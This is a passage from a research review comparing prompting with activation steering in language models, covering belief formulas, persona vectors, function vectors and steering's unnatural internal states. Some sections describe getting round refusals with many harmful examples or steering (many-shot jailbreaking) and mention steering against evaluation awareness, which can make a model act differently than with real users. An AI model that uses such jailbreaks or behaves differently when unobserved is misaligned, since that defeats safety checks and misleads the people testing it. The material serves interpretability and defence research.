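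This flexibility is also a weakness, because if a vector fails, a defender of the theory can always say that a is close to zero for that vector. The theory also doesn't cover the hiring experiments, where the edit removed information instead of adding a vector. Finding that one method fails and the other works therefore neither supports nor refutes the theory, which can only be tested by its numerical predictions.

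### Testing the formula

Bigelow and colleagues used five sets of 1,000 statements, one each on psychopathy, Machiavellianism, narcissism, moral nihilism and the belief that life has no meaning. The model reads a statement, such as one about doing whatever it takes to get what one wants, and answers yes or no to whether it would say that. The answer that matches the trait or belief is "no" for half of the statements, so a steering vector can't succeed just by pushing the model toward "yes".

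The researchers put between 0 and 128 answered examples before each question. They tested 25 different numbers of examples at each of 29 steering strengths, and averaged the model's probabilities over 100 prompts for each combination. They then fitted the formula's four constants to the resulting 725 averages for each model and persona. To test the fit, they left out a few neighbouring strengths at a time and predicted the missing results from the rest. They also predicted the switch points, the number of examples at which the matching answer becomes the more likely one.

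| Model | Correlation between predicted and actual probabilities | Correlation between predicted and actual switch points |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.98 | 0.91 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.97 | 0.97 |

The formula did equally well on probabilities in the larger Llama-3.1-70B (0.98), which began to adopt the personas after only a few examples. It did somewhat worse on traits that models claim more readily, such as an interest in science or music (0.87).

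If the formula is right, developers could use it to defend against many-shot jailbreaking, in which an attacker fills a long prompt with examples of an AI giving harmful answers. They could estimate how many examples an attack needs and how far steering the model away from harmful answers would raise that number.

The correlations are less impressive than they look, because the results change smoothly and most of the omitted strengths lay between strengths the researchers used for fitting. A harder test would be to fit the formula to prompts without steering and to steering without examples, then predict every combination. Bigelow and colleagues also note that the formula fits averages better than raw data.

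Independent work supports the steering half of the theory. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau, 2026) proves that in a simplified language model, the probability of a steered concept follows an S-shaped curve as the strength increases. The paper also reports experiments that steered real models toward concepts such as joy and evil, with another model judging whether the concept appeared in the text. These curves were mostly S-shaped too, although some models produced strings of punctuation at certain strengths.

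The theory can also extend beyond yes-or-no concepts. In *Stories in Space*, Bigelow, Sarfati and colleagues (2026) had a model read stories and asked it after each sentence how happy, sad, angry, surprising, frightening or disgusting the story was. Its answers moved through a space with only a few dimensions, where related emotions lay close together. The researchers could predict the answers from activations recorded while the model read the story, before it saw any question. Steering toward happiness shifted the model's path toward the happy region of this space. One belief can apparently have several dimensions, and steering along one may change the others.

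### Where the formula breaks down

According to the formula, stronger steering should make a matching answer ever more certain. In Llama-3.1-8B this held only for strengths between −3 and 3 on the three dark traits, and between −1.5 and 1.5 on the two nihilist personas. At much higher strengths, matching answers fell back toward 50%, even when the prompt contained many examples.

Taimeskhanov and colleagues' theory suggests a reason. A model rescales its activations to a standard size before each step of processing. If the steering vector is a hundred times larger than everything else, rescaling shrinks the prompt's contribution to almost nothing, and the output no longer depends on the prompt. A model that gives the same answer to every statement will match the persona on exactly half of them, because the matching answer is "no" half the time.

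*Why Steering Works* (2026) gives a related explanation of why strong steering makes a model's text worse. It separates the model's preference for a concept from its ability to produce coherent, valid answers, and finds that this ability declines mainly when steering pushes activations outside their normal range.

Bigelow and colleagues found no clear effect of steering in Microsoft's phi-4-mini-instruct. They suggest that the model may not represent beliefs along a straight line, or that their method of building steering vectors may have failed. The first explanation is plausible, since *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) found that in numerical tasks the activations behind a model's predictions can lie along strongly curved surfaces. Adding a steering vector moves activations in a straight line, which soon takes them off such a surface.

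Steering also typically worked in only one or a few layers, such as layer 12 in Llama-3.1-8B. Either the model represents the belief in those layers, or this kind of vector happens to work there.

### Examples and instructions

The prompts in these experiments were lists of examples, but the prompts that failed in hiring and in safety tests were instructions. The formula has no term for instructions. "Answer ruthlessly" contains no examples, so N is zero, yet it may change the model's answers completely. A researcher could assign each instruction a fixed amount of evidence, but she would have to measure it separately for every wording, so the formula would no longer predict anything about a new wording.

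Instructions and examples may also work differently inside the model. *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?* (2025) compared the components that carry a task when the prompt gives instructions with those that carry it when the prompt gives examples. The two sets overlapped only partly.

An experiment with coin tosses shows how far apart two kinds of prompt can be. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Future*, either showed models a sequence of tosses or told them the probability of heads. They then measured the model's belief in two ways: by having it continue the sequence and by asking how many heads to expect in the next 100 tosses. This table gives the results for Llama-3.1-8B, where 1 means that the answer fully followed the information and 0 means that it ignored it:

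| | Continuing the sequence | Stating an estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Shown 64 tosses | 0.74 | 0.02 |
| Told the probability | 0.01 | 0.99 |

This is a double dissociation between two kinds of prompt, with no steering involved. A steering vector made from the sequences changed the model's continuations but not its estimates, just as the sequences themselves did. If Llama-3.1-8B has two separate beliefs about the coin, the split between them doesn't match the split between prompting and steering.

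The split was much smaller in some larger models. In Qwen3.8-27B, the estimate followed the observed tosses almost completely (0.97).

### Saying and doing

The persona questions ask whether the model would say a statement, so they measure self-report. Agreeing that it would do anything to get its way is different from manipulating someone, and a model's reports need not change together with its behaviour. Bigelow and colleagues also included one task that measured performance, in which a model sorted sentences from financial news into positive, neutral and negative after seeing examples with swapped labels. The formula's predictions of how often the model would use the swapped labels had a correlation of 0.96 with how often it did, although the model needed many more examples than it did for the personas. This extends the result beyond self-report, but relabelling sentences is a skill and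 not much like a personality trait.

*Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026), which did not use steering, provides the best evidence that one belief can govern both a model's statements and its decisions. Smolin and Wilder gave models 500 cases in each of three areas: patients who might have kidney disease, games of Werewolf in which one player has a secret role, and social science experiments with unknown results. They collected 16 answers for each case, some probabilities and others decisions or bets.

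In the most capable models, a single number per case predicted most answers well. The researchers could infer that number from the model's stated probabilities and use it to predict the model's decisions, or do the reverse, and adding a second number did not detectably improve the predictions. Weaker models were much less consistent. The idea of one belief is therefore more plausible for current frontier models than for the small models that researchers usually steer. But these were beliefs about facts in the world, and a model could be consistent about kidney disease without being consistent about its own character.

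### Two causes of one answer

Even a perfect fit would not prove that examples and steering change the same belief. The log odds of "yes" against "no" are the difference between the scores that the model's last layer gives to the two words, so the effects of any two processes that each add a fixed amount to that difference will add up in log odds. The formula would fit just as well if the examples taught the model to copy a pattern of answers while the vector changed how the model represents its own character.

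*Belief or Circuitry?* (Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason not to infer a mechanism from a good fit. Kowalyshyn and colleagues showed Llama-3.1-8B long sequences of words in which each word was a neighbour of the last on a hidden map, either a grid or a ring. The model gradually learned to predict neighbours, and a version of Bigelow and colleagues' curve described its progress. But when Kowalyshyn and colleagues edited the activations, the results suggested that two mechanisms were working in parallel. One copied pairs of words that had recently appeared together, and the other represented the whole map. The evidence for this division is suggestive rather than conclusive, but it shows that a single curve is compatible with more than one mechanism.

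A stronger test would check a prediction of the theory that requires more than one measure. In the worked example, 16 examples and a steering strength of 2 produce the same log odds. If those log odds are all that matters, the prompted and steered models should give the same results on any other measure of the same belief, though their activations may differ. In one experiment on refusals, *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (2026) found that prompts full of examples could get round refusals, as steering does, without reproducing the steered activations.

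Li and colleagues ran a test of this kind. They added a vector once, at the end of a sequence of 16 tosses, so that the model's next prediction changed about as much as it would have if the tosses themselves had been different. Then they showed the model 16 new tosses and measured how much of the original effect was left:

| Model | Left from real tosses | Left from the steering vector |
|---|---|---|
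| Llama-3.1-8B | 42% | At most 12% |
| Qwen3-8B | 43% | At most 24% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 29% | 34% to 61% |

In the two smaller models, new tosses nearly eliminated the steered belief but only weakened the one that came from real tosses. A neutral passage about a library, as long as the new tosses, left the steered belief intact, so the tosses caused the loss, not the extra text. Li and colleagues think that a model looks back at the text each time it answers instead of keeping count of its evidence, and a steering vector leaves no text to look back at. This explanation doesn't obviously cover Qwen3.8-27B, which kept the steered belief at least as well as the one from real tosses. That model has a different architecture, which carries information forward in a running state as well as through attention.

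The result doesn't directly contradict Bigelow and colleagues, who kept their vector switched on while the model read the examples. When Li and colleagues did the same, the vector added a constant amount to the log odds in Llama-3.1-8B, as in the formula. In Qwen3.8-27B the amount grew as new tosses arrived, and in Qwen3-8B the vector had no effect until there were new tosses. Simple addition may therefore hold only for some models and tasks.

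The difference isn't unique to steering. Li and colleagues also compared a full list of 64 tosses with a one-line summary of the same tosses, using only cases where the model gave the same estimate after both. In four of six models, 16 new tosses moved the estimates based on the summary 1.6 to 2.2 times as far as those based on the full list. In a fifth model, they moved the summary-based estimates less than half as far. By this standard, two prompts that contain the same evidence don't produce the same belief either.

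## What do instructions change inside a model?

Bigelow and colleagues' formula could fit a model's answers even if prompts and steering changed different things inside it. A more direct check is to record the model's activations while it follows an instruction and compare the change with a steering vector. For simple traits such as sycophancy, one direction in each layer reproduces most of a prompt's effect. More complex instructions can't be captured by a single direction. Instructions and examples also work partly through different components of the model.

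### A prompt's effect at each token

Heyman and Vandeputte compared a model's activations for the same reply with and without a prompt to be sycophantic. The prompt's effect was strongest at sentence boundaries and at points where the reply could become more or less sycophantic, such as the word before the model agrees or disagrees with the user.

The effect also varied between layers. Some layers contributed almost nothing except at the first few tokens of the question, while others contributed throughout the reply. In eight of nine combinations of model and trait, the last layer with a large contribution was either the layer researchers had already chosen for steering or the one just before it. Prompts and steering vectors therefore seem to act at a similar depth, although they could still shift activations in different directions there.

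### Imitating a prompt

Heyman and Vandeputte then built a steering method that imitates these effects. It keeps a single direction in each layer it edits but calculates a separate strength for every token:

new activation = old activation + overall strength × token strength × direction

token strength = w · (old activation) + b, or 0 if that is negative

Training sets the direction, the weights w and the number b so that the edited activations come as close as possible to the prompted ones. Suppose the direction is (0.6, 0.8), w is (1, 0.5), b is −2 and the overall strength is 1. A token with activation (2, 1) gets a strength of 2 + 0.5 − 2 = 0.5, so its activation becomes (2.3, 1.4). A token with activation (1, 1) would get −0.5, so the method leaves its activation unchanged.

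This table compares several versions on three traits (evil, sycophancy and hallucination). The scores, from 0 to 100, are averages for how strongly the replies showed the trait when they were as coherent as prompted ones:

| Method | Llama-3.2-3B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in means, one layer | 28.9 | 30.2 | 34.8 |
| Imitation with constant strength, one layer | 57.4 | 50.1 | 48.8 |
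| Imitation with varying strength, one layer | 66.8 | 74.7 | 60.9 |
| Imitation with constant strength, all layers | 95.8 | 91.3 | 83.6 |
| Imitation with varying strength, all layers | 92.5 | 96.4 | 83.9 |
| Prompt | 91.5 | 95.7 | 71.6 |

Varying the steering strength clearly helps when the method edits one layer, but a constant strength does about as well when it edits every layer. Heyman and Vandeputte suggest that the model redistributes the effect of a constant edit to the appropriate tokens in later layers. Their measurements support this. Adding a vector in one layer initially left the activations further from the prompted ones than no steering did, but a few layers later they were closer.

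In the small Llama model, from layer 10 onward, the full imitation also came closer to a prompt's activations than a differently worded prompt for the same trait did. Averaging may explain part of this result. The method learns one edit for each trait from five different instructions, so the edit should end up near their average, which is usually closer to each of the five than they are to one another.

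So one direction per layer is enough to produce these traits. Only a mediation test could show whether the prompt's effect depends on those directions.

### Instructions that need more than one direction

The imitation worked less well on formatting instructions. For several types of instruction, training barely brought the edited activations closer to the prompted ones. Heyman and Vandeputte conclude that in those cases a single direction can't express what the prompt does.

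Heyman and Vandeputte also trained a version only to make the prompted text more likely, without using the prompted activations. This version did worse than the imitation on personality traits but better on formatting. Phi-3-mini, a small Microsoft model, followed 69.0% of the formatting instructions with this version, compared with 48.8% with the imitation and 72.5% with the prompt. An edit can therefore produce nearly the same behaviour as a prompt without closely reproducing its effect on the activations. They have tested only single instructions, not the long system prompts that companies write for their chatbots.

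Bigoulaeva, Rohweder and colleagues (2026), in *Patches of Nonlinearity*, offer a possible reason why one direction may not be enough. They gave small OLMo-2 models an instruction such as "Given an animal, state whether or not it can fly", followed by an animal. They recorded the activations at the instruction's final full stop or colon, then copied them into a filler token placed before an animal in a prompt without the instruction. This moved the correct answer up the model's ranking of possible next words. The model had computed those activations before it reached the animal, so it must already have stored a summary of the instruction.

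Copying the activations from two layers at once typically helped more than the sum of the improvements from copying each layer separately. Bigoulaeva and colleagues found this pattern in the words' scores as well as in their rankings, which exaggerate this kind of effect because a small rise in score can take a word from tenth place to first. They think the stored summary selects which pathways the later layers use to answer the question. If they are right, testing one layer at a time will underestimate what the model has stored, and a vector taken from one layer may carry only part of an instruction.

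### Persona vectors

The data on evil, sycophancy and hallucination came from a procedure that Runjin Chen and others published in 2025. A language model writes five instructions that encourage a trait, five that discourage it, and questions that might bring it out. The model under study answers the questions under each instruction, and a judge model removes replies that are incoherent or don't show the intended behaviour. The persona vector is the difference between the model's mean activations for the encouraged replies and for the discouraged ones. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) used the same approach to make vectors for 240 traits, including "speculative" and "acerbic".

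If a system prompt works by moving activations along a persona vector, the size of that movement should predict how strongly the reply shows the trait. This requires that prompts asking for more of the trait move the activations further, and that the movement changes the reply.

*Neural Transparency* (2025), which develops an interface for predicting how a personalized chatbot will behave, supports the first. A model wrote five system prompts for each of five levels of a trait, and the prompts' scores along the persona vector rose roughly linearly with the level. The relationship was notably weak for hallucination, which the paper attributes to the complexity of that behaviour. The steering results support the second, since adding these vectors changes replies.

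These results do not fully establish the prediction. A prompt could produce the trait in some other way while moving the activations too little along the vector to matter. It is also much easier to distinguish a prompt that demands flattery from one that barely mentions it than to rank two mildly flattering prompts. Using the vector to catch a prompt with a subtle, unintended effect requires the finer comparison.

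### Vectors made from prompts

Persona vectors are computed from prompted replies, so prompts should be expected to move activations along them. Suppose one instruction shifts the activations by (4, 3) and the opposite instruction shifts them by (−3, 4). These shifts are at right angles, so their cosine similarity is 0. If the replies are otherwise alike, the persona vector is the difference, (7, −1), and its cosine similarity with the first shift is 0.71. This similarity follows from how the vector was computed, though in a real model, with thousands of dimensions, 0.71 would look like strong evidence that the prompt and the vector act on the same thing.

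The overlap is some evidence, because it could have failed to extend to new prompts and questions. But a convincing test needs a vector from another source.

Ye and colleagues made steering vectors from answers alone, with no instruction in the text, then removed the part of each vector that pointed along a direction taken from prompts just before the model answered. Steering success fell from 28.1% to 20.8% in Gemma-2 9B and from 19.3% to 12.3% in Qwen2.5-7B. The answers and prompts evidently share something that matters for steering, even when the answer text contains no instruction. Most of the effect survived the removal, so the overlap was only partial. When the vectors came from prompts and answers together, removing the shared part lowered success more, from 52.1% to 30.5% in Gemma.

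Even a real overlap can be misleading. *Many Biases, One Circuit* (2026) studies how often Llama-3.1-8B "caves", or gives in to a cue in the prompt. Steering the base model with the change in activations that fine-tuning had caused raised its caving rate from 0.18 to 0.87. The paper compares two other vectors with that one, using the same layer:

| Source of the vector | Cosine similarity with the fine-tuning vector | Caving rate when steered |
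|---|---|---|
| Eight ordinary dialogue turns before the prompt | 0.64 | 0.53 |
| Fine-tuning, measured on prompts that weren't multiple-choice | 0.70 | 0.28 |

The vector with the higher cosine similarity had a much smaller effect on behaviour. Steering depends on which part of a vector affects the later layers, but cosine similarity treats all parts alike.

### Instructions and examples

A user can get a model to name the capital of Egypt by writing the instruction "Map a country to its capital city" or by giving examples, such as Japan with Tokyo and Chile with Santiago. Guy Davidson and colleagues compared the two methods in *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*.

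Each attention layer contains separate units called attention heads, which look up information from earlier tokens in different ways. For each task, researchers averaged every head's output over prompts that the model answered correctly. They then inserted these averages one at a time into prompts with no useful information, such as lists of examples with shuffled answers, and measured how much more likely the correct answer became. The sum of the average outputs of the 20 most helpful heads is called a function vector. Adding it to the activations can make a model perform the task without being asked.

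Function vectors made from instructions raised accuracy from below 20% to above 50% in the best models. But the 20 attention heads that mattered most for instructions were mostly different from the 20 that mattered most for examples. The two lists shared seven heads in Llama-3.2-3B and four in Llama-3.1-8B. Two random lists of 20 from the larger model's 1,024 heads would usually share none, so instructions and examples do rely on some of the same heads.

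Adding both function vectors usually worked better than adding either alone. In some models, however, adding the same vector twice worked about as well, so part of the benefit came from a stronger intervention rather than extra information. Davidson and colleagues also note that the tasks were simple and that another method might find a common representation that theirs missed.

In *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) searched for attention heads whose output, when translated into words, describes the task. On antonym tasks, for example, some heads in Llama-3.1-8B produce "opposite" and "reverse". On average, 73% of these heads were the same whether the prompt used instructions or examples.

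That figure depends on a generous definition. A head counted if at least one of its top ten words matched a list of terms for the task in at least 10% of the prompts. Better evidence comes from copying the heads' average outputs into a bare prompt such as "Japan:". Outputs from instructions and from examples improved accuracy by similar amounts, while outputs from a related task, such as naming a country's currency, did not have the same effect. The heads accounted for 10% to 90% of performance, depending on the task, so this result is compatible with the differences that Davidson and colleagues found.

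Yang and colleagues also looked at prompts that fail. A model asked which company makes the Bluesmobile may answer "The Blues Brothers", the film in which the car appears, instead of "Dodge". In failures like this, the heads that describe the task tended to be less active. When the researchers replaced the heads' outputs with amplified averages from successful prompts, the model answered some of the questions correctly. In those cases, the internal edit worked where the prompt had failed, even though both act through the same heads, because the prompt hadn't activated them enough.

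### Telling a model to change its own activations

A user can also directly instruct a model to change its internal state. *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (Ji-An, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) borrows a method from neuroscience called neurofeedback, in which people watch a measure of their own brain activity and try to raise or lower it.

Researchers gave Llama and Qwen models up to 256 sentences about moral and immoral behaviour. Each sentence had a label, 0 or 1, that depended on where the model's own activations for that sentence lay along a chosen axis. The researchers then told the model to imitate one of the labels. In one version of the task, the model wrote a new sentence. In the other, the researchers supplied a random sentence, so the model could imitate the label only by changing its activations as it processed that sentence.

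The models could control their activations with supplied sentences as well as their own, but control was much weaker with the supplied ones, and close to zero in early layers. A model that writes its own sentence can choose words that produce the right activations, just as someone can raise their heart rate by running upstairs, but it can't choose the words of a supplied sentence.

Control also depended on the axis. It was best for one that separated moral from immoral sentences, and better for axes along which activations vary a lot than for those along which they vary little. Control was also imprecise: for some high-variation axes, labels based on a different axis usually moved the activations more than labels based on the axis itself. A researcher can add a vector in any direction, but on this evidence can use this kind of prompt to control activations along only some directions.

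Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, thinks the activations in the result with supplied sentences may reflect what the model was preparing to write, because a prompt full of labelled sentences implies that it should write something similar. In the paper's own experiment, Lindsey asked Claude models to write an unrelated sentence while either thinking or not thinking about something such as aquariums. The instructions made clear that the sentence didn't have to be about aquariums, but Lindsey concedes that this only reduces the problem.

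All the models' activations aligned more closely with the aquarium vector when the models were told to think about aquariums than when they were told not to. In most models, the alignment was above the level for unrelated words even when the instruction was not to think about aquariums. Mentioning aquariums evidently increases the alignment, and "don't" only partly reduces this effect. The difference between positive and negative wording was much weaker or absent in sentences that weren't instructions, such as "I don't often think about aquariums", so the models were responding to more than whether the phrase was positive or negative.

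In Claude Opus 4.1, the aquarium signal faded by the last layer, where the model chooses its next word, but it persisted there in the older Claude 3 models. Lindsey suggests that the older models represented the thought partly as an impulse to say the word, while the newer one could represent it silently.

This experiment also has the circularity problem, since Lindsey made the vectors from activations recorded when the model was about to talk about each subject. Khezresmaeilzadeh, Azizi and colleagues (2026), in *Did I See It or Think It?*, ran a similar experiment that largely avoids this problem. They used Gemma-3-27B, which can process images as well as text. The model produced a fixed sentence, such as "This is a photo of a dog", while instructed either to imagine another object or not to think about that object.

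With vectors made from text, activations in the later layers were closer to the object's vector under "imagine" than under "do not think about" for 95% to 99% of 150 objects, compared with 35% to 59% for unrelated objects. When the vectors were instead made from the model's activations while it processed pictures of the objects, the same difference appeared for 85% to 93% of them. Similar wording can't explain this overlap, because a verbal instruction moved the activations along directions that came from images. The percentages show how many objects had the difference, not how large it was, so an instruction's effect could still be much weaker than that of a typical steering vector.

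## Can steering produce internal states that no prompt can?

Strictly speaking, it can. In *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, Aayush Mishra, Daniel Khashabi and Anqi Liu prove that the probability of any prompt exactly reproducing a steered model's activations is zero. But the theorem reveals little about behaviour, because two differently worded prompts almost never produce identical activations either. It matters more how far steering moves a model from its ordinary states and whether it works through the same parts of the model as ordinary text.

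### Why no prompt matches

A model has a fixed vocabulary and a maximum prompt length, so the number of possible prompts is finite, though enormous. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10^50 prompts that are ten tokens long. Activations are lists of numbers that can vary continuously, so a finite set of prompts reaches only scattered points in activation space. Mishra et al. call the rest holes. The word "non-surjective" in their title means that the function from prompts to activations misses some points.

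We would expect a push in a random direction to land in a hole. The proof makes this precise, using an earlier result by Nikolaou and others that two different prompts almost surely (with probability 1) produce different activations. It has three steps:

1. Take the squared distance between the steered activation and the activation from some other prompt, and treat it as a function of the model's weights and the steering vector. The two activations match only where this function is zero.
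2. The function is "real-analytic", a strong form of smoothness. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set so thin that a random choice has no chance of hitting it, just as a dart has no chance of hitting a line with no width.
3. The function isn't zero everywhere. If the steering vector is zero, the function gives the distance between two ordinary prompts' activations, which Nikolaou's result says is almost surely above zero.

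For random weights and a random steering vector, the probability that even one prompt produces the steered state is zero. Ordinary training preserves this property.

Researchers compute real steering vectors from the model's own activations, so the vectors aren't random and can produce exactly the same activation as a prompt. For example, adding the early "Love" minus "Hate" vector to the activation for "Hate" gives the activation for "Love". The theorem for difference-in-means vectors excludes such cases by requiring at least two texts on each side, with some variation in their lengths and words. Mishra and colleagues also prove that a vector designed to produce a match at one token almost surely fails to produce one at the next.

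### Two searches for a matching prompt

Nobody can try every prompt, so the researchers ran two narrower searches on three models with about a billion parameters or fewer. They steered the models by either removing the direction associated with refusal or adding an "evil" persona vector, and used ten test prompts for each.

The first search worked backwards from activations to a prompt. It tested each token in the vocabulary until one produced the activation recorded at the first position, kept that token, and moved on to the next position. This recovered the original prompt from ordinary activations every time. With steered activations, it failed at the first token for every model and prompt.

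The researchers then picked the nearest token at each position instead of requiring a match. This mostly recovered the original prompt, even with stronger steering, and the model answered it as usual. Steered activations are apparently closer to the same prompt's unsteered activations than to those of another prompt. But the search considered only prompts of the same length, so it could not have found the original question preceded by an instruction, which is how people usually prompt a model.

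The second search allowed longer prompts. The researchers put 1 to 64 examples of a model complying with harmful requests before the test request, then compared the resulting activations with the steered ones. In the Llama model, the activations were closest to the steered ones with no examples and moved further away as examples were added, even though 32 or 64 examples began to get round the model's refusals. In the other models, the distance grew only slightly. Mishra and his co-authors conclude that examples and steering get round refusals by different mechanisms.

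That may be true, but total distance is a poor way to test it. Suppose steering moves an activation 5 units along the refusal direction. Without examples, the activation is 5 units from the steered state. Now suppose that adding 64 examples to the prompt also moves the activation 5 units along that direction, but moves it 12 units in other directions because the examples introduce new topics and make the prompt longer. The activation is then 12 units from the steered state. The examples would have the same effect on refusal as steering, but they would put the activation much further from the steered state than using no examples. Measuring only the movement along the refusal direction would have been more informative.

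### Exact equality is too strict

Different activations don't necessarily mean different dispositions. The prompts "Be polite" and "Please be polite" almost surely produce different activations, but they can produce the same disposition.

Tiny random noise also takes a model outside the set of states that prompts can reach, but the resulting state may still be very close to one in that set. Similarly, a number chosen at random between 0 and 1 is almost surely not a fraction, yet there are fractions as close to it as you like. The theorem does not establish how close prompts can get to a steered state, and the researchers leave that question for future work.

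A model's activations can differ slightly when a computer processes several prompts in one batch instead of one at a time. The researchers ran their first search in batches, so they had to count near matches as matches.

Different activations can also lead to the same text. In one of the paper's smaller experiments, the researchers showed the Llama model a steered answer and told it to copy the answer. The model copied it word for word, but its activations still didn't match the steered ones.

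The theorem therefore doesn't show that prompts can't produce the same behaviour as steering. Mishra and colleagues are right to warn that a user who can only type prompts may not be able to produce a steered behaviour, but finding out requires trying prompts.

They also use the theorem to argue that steering and examples aren't equivalent, contrary to Bigelow and colleagues' account, which treats both as changes to one belief. But that account only requires the two to produce equal log odds, not equal activations. The inner-state view of dispositions also allows two activations to have the same position along the sycophancy direction and differ in every other way.

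### Distance from ordinary states

Large departures from a model's ordinary states can matter. In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) asked Llama 3.1 8B questions such as what day comes four days after Monday. The model's average activations for the seven possible answers form a loop that follows the order of the week.

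A straight line between two days cuts across that loop. If the loop were a circle of radius 1, the line between opposite points would pass through the center, one unit away from anything the model ordinarily produces. The researchers moved activations from one day to another in 50 steps, either along the loop or in a straight line. The model's answer passed through the days in order along the loop, but jumped between days that aren't next to each other along the straight line.

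The same contrast appeared for months, letters and people's ages. Near the middle of the straight line, unrelated words in some cases became more likely than any single sensible answer. For ages, distances along the curve in activation space had a correlation of 0.999 with differences in the model's answers, compared with 0.36 for straight-line distances.

So some steered states are unnatural, and this affects what the model writes. But days and ages have an obvious order, and traits such as sycophancy may not form such neat curves. *Why Steering Works* argues more generally that strong steering damages text because it produces unnatural states, but its mathematical model partly assumes this link.

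Internal edits often push activations outside their usual range, which isn't always a problem. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, examined three popular kinds of edit, including one based on differences in means. All three produced activations outside the natural distribution, even when the model behaved as intended. This divergence is harmless for many purposes if later layers ignore it, but more worrying if it activates a part of the model that is normally inactive.

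### Getting the right answer by an unused route

An edit can produce exactly the behaviour a researcher expects without using the mechanism she thinks she has found. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, illustrate this with a tiny network that copies its input. For an input x, it computes three internal numbers, (x, 0, x), and then its output:

output = 0 × first + 2 × second + 1 × third

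An input of 1 gives (1, 0, 1) and an output of 1. An input of 5 gives (5, 0, 5) and an output of 5. Only the third number carries the input to the output. The first has no effect on the output, and the second could affect it but is always zero.

We now run the network on 1, but set the position of its internal numbers along the direction (0.71, 0.71, 0) to the value for an input of 5. This resembles the midpoint edit in the hiring experiment, except that the target comes from another input. The position rises from 0.71 to 3.54, which adds (2, 2, 0) to the internal numbers and gives (3, 2, 1). The output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5.

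The edit left the third number at 1 and worked entirely through the second, which the network never normally uses. The chosen direction combines this second number, which can affect the output but is the same for every input, with another that varies with the input but has no effect on the output. The edit can therefore mislead the researcher into thinking they have found where the network stores its input.

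Makelov and his co-authors found the same effect in GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model. Given a sentence like "When Mary and John went shopping, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". They searched for directions that carry the order of the two names and edited them to make the model choose "John". The percentages below show how much of the model's preference for the right name the edits removed. A figure above 100% means the model preferred the wrong name on average.

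| What they replaced | In one feed-forward layer | In the residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| Position along the direction they found | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The same, without the part of the direction considered unable to affect the answer | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| All the activations at that point | −8% | 123.6% |

Editing one direction in the feed-forward layer had a large effect, but replacing all of the layer's activations had almost none. If the layer normally passed information about the order of the names to the rest of the model, the full replacement should have worked at least as well. The researchers could even find a direction with a stronger effect after replacing the layer's weights with random numbers.

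Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* that the test in the second row can also reject a correct direction. In the tiny network, the correct direction is (0, 0, 1), which picks out the third number. Editing along it changes the output from 1 to 5, as it should. But when they removed the part of this direction that can't affect the output, the edit changed the output only to 1.8.

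The same calculation gives 2.6 for the misleading direction, so the test favours the wrong direction. These figures depend on leaving each direction at its reduced length after removing part of it. Scaling the remainder back to length 1 gives 5 for both directions. Either way, the test can't identify the right direction in this network.

Wu and colleagues also consider the GPT-2 evidence weak, because editing the feed-forward layer changed the model's choice of name at most 4.2% of the time. They reject the word "illusion" and see the results as discoveries about how a network spreads information across many numbers. Makelov and colleagues had argued that a large shift in preference from editing a single layer is significant even if the final choice rarely changes, since several parts of a model usually contribute to the same task.

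The last row of the table is better evidence than the second because it doesn't depend on the disputed test. However, the layer could still carry the information twice, in two signals that cancel out. Makelov and his co-authors think this is unlikely, and the result with random weights supports their view.

Most steering vectors are less exposed to this problem. Researchers usually add them to the residual stream, which carries everything that earlier layers have computed for a token. They also usually compute the vectors from averages rather than searching for the direction with the largest effect.

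### Difference in means can do it too

Grant and colleagues give an example with an ordinary difference-in-means vector. Their small network takes four numbers and has three units, each of which outputs its value if positive and 0 otherwise. The network answers "A" if the total is above zero and "B" if it isn't. There are two kinds of A input and two kinds of B input, and the vector from the average B to the average A is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5).

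| Input | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, first kind | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| A, second kind | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| B, either kind | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B, first kind, plus the vector | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B, second kind, plus the vector | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

The vector changes the answer to "A" for both kinds of B input. For the first kind, it works through unit 3, which no real input activates. For the second, it works through unit 1, as some real A inputs do. The answers alone don't show that the vector worked differently in the two cases.

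Such an effect can also stay hidden until the context changes. When the network is extended with a third answer, "C", the same edit gives "A" in some contexts and "C" in others where the network would not ordinarily answer "C". A steering vector that seems safe in one set of tests could therefore cause problems in other contexts. Grant and colleagues have no general way to tell which departures from natural activations are harmful. They did train some edits to stay closer to natural activations, and in small artificial networks, the closer edits tended to work better on new cases.

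Much less is known about the pathways that steering uses in real language models. *What Drives Representation Steering?* (2026) found that refusal steering weakened by only about 9% when the vector could not change which earlier tokens each attention head attended to. A prompt, by contrast, adds new tokens for the model to attend to. The two methods therefore begin differently, but they could still rely on the same later steps, as the internal edit and the successful prompts did in Yang, Li and colleagues' experiment.

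This question matters because steering against evaluation awareness could make a model misbehave through a pathway that is inactive in ordinary use. The result would then be a poor predictor of how the model will act with real users.

### Models that recover from steering

If a model could detect that a steered state was abnormal, that would be evidence that steering had put it in an unusual state. The self-corrections in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* look like this kind of detection. McKenzie, Pepper and others asked five models everyday questions, such as how to organize a closet, while steering them toward unrelated topics at every token.

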